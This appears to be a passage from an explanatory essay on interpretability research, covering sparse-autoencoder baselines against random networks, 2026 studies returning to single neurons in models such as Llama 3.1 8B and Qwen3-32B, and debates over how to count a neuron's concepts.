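A model with random parameters still starts from the same pattern wherever a given word occurs, though the pattern might be meaningless. An autoencoder can learn an entry for the pattern that "triangle" produces, and "the word 'triangle'" will describe that entry very well. Heap and colleagues found that entries from random models tended to respond to one word or a few, at every depth. In trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features.

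They also tried a small simulation in which two numbers represented three signals that were usually weak, much as two neurons represent four subjects in the table. Passing the numbers through a random network preserved much of this structure. So an autoencoder may find superposition that comes from the data rather than from training.

A high score therefore shows that someone can describe when an entry is active, as they can for cells in the retina. It doesn't show that the network has learned a concept. Heap and colleagues accept that some entries from trained models clearly reflect learning, but the usual scores don't distinguish these from the rest. They recommend that researchers routinely compare their results with those from random networks and measure how abstract the features are.

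### The return to single neurons

In 2026, several groups returned to studying individual neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete" rather than "managers". They estimated how much each neuron affected the choice between a singular and a plural verb. Then they left the most important neurons alone and fixed all the others at their average activity.

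When researchers held all but about 200 neurons fixed, the model preferred the right verb almost as strongly as before. When they held only those 200 fixed, the preference almost disappeared. Autoencoder entries offered no clear advantage. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because researchers had used a layer's output, which combines the contributions of all its neurons. Using each neuron's own activity reduced the number of components needed about a hundredfold.

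In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for the intermediate step from the city to its state, and could change the model's answer by changing their activity. This is much better evidence than a label that fits, because it shows that the model uses those neurons for that step.

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, published a bolder claim in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers, himself included, misread the evidence for superposition. He now thinks the neuron for cat faces and car fronts detects a V shape common to both. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that the neuron also fires at fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes push its activity in the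 opposite direction.

According to Cammarata, most neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things have spread from one meaning to related ones. One neuron at first detected the letters "iy". During training it came to respond to "diy" as well, and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would find no connection between them.

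In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. A neuron that was positive for dogs and negative for violins would count as two poles with one job each, though someone counting whole neurons might call it polysemantic.

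Cammarata says the figure also depends on how much weak activity researchers include and what they regard as "one thing". For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* but also weakly to other sea voyages and steam engines, so researchers could disagree about whether it has one job.

Estimates of how much of a network can be interpreted can change greatly even when the network stays the same. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in an early language model, GPT-2 XL. He now thinks that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 of them have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Some of this improvement comes from better tools, but the two figures may also reflect different standards. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi warns against comparing the 1.7 per cent directly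 with the 90 per cent for a different model, Qwen3-32B. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose.

### How far the verdict depends on what counts as one concept

Husserl's point about likeness applies here, since any two things are alike in some respect. Cats and cars are both common in city streets, for example, so a researcher could have found a description that covered both even if the neuron had mixed them at random. The V shape is a better description because it helps predict what else the neuron will respond to. The neuron fires at pool tables but not at a snail's shell, which we wouldn't expect if it responded to things found in streets.

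Even if the V-shape description is right, the neuron does not specifically represent cats or cars. It would cleanly match only the V-shape, a concept nobody was looking for. Someone who wants to find where the network represents cats would still need to combine this neuron with others.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) accept that calling a neuron polysemantic can depend on what one counts as a single concept. They therefore group a neuron's activity by how it interacts with other neurons, and ask how many different jobs the neuron does. In the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had one job or one that was far more important than the rest, though some were genuinely polysemantic. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare "Tornado" mode. The two concepts seem unrelated, though a researcher who counted shared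 spelling might treat them as one because both words end in "ado".

Tigges and colleagues also tested whether written descriptions of neurons could predict their activity. Given a description, a language model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy which passages would activate the neuron. But it only had to distinguish them from random text, and a passage about Colorado is much easier to tell from random text than from a passage about Wyoming. In a harder test, language models used the descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word fragments.

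Another approach is to examine what a neuron adds to the model's calculations. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer. The neuron could still fire in response to many unrelated things, since they counted only what it contributed.

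One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active when the next words in a text should name the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and also when they should name the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". The neuron therefore has a single function when defined by its output, though someone who looked only at the text that activates it would say that it mixes computer security with the Bible.

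That job concerns a name, though, which the password-cracking program and the evangelist share only by accident. Someone who understands both topics doesn't confuse the two. If the model also distinguishes them, it must use other neurons to do so, and this neuron can't be where its concept of either is located.

Shone and Dunlap found that facts are also usually spread out. They generally had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. A distributed code can therefore have parts that make sense individually, unlike the five-unit patterns in the earlier example. Nanda worries that it will still be hard to guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron may play a further role in some combination of neurons that nobody has examined.

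Single neurons are also less useful when researchers are looking for a concept they have already defined. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. People define "harmful" for their own purposes, and a model trained to predict text need not have a neuron that matches their definition.
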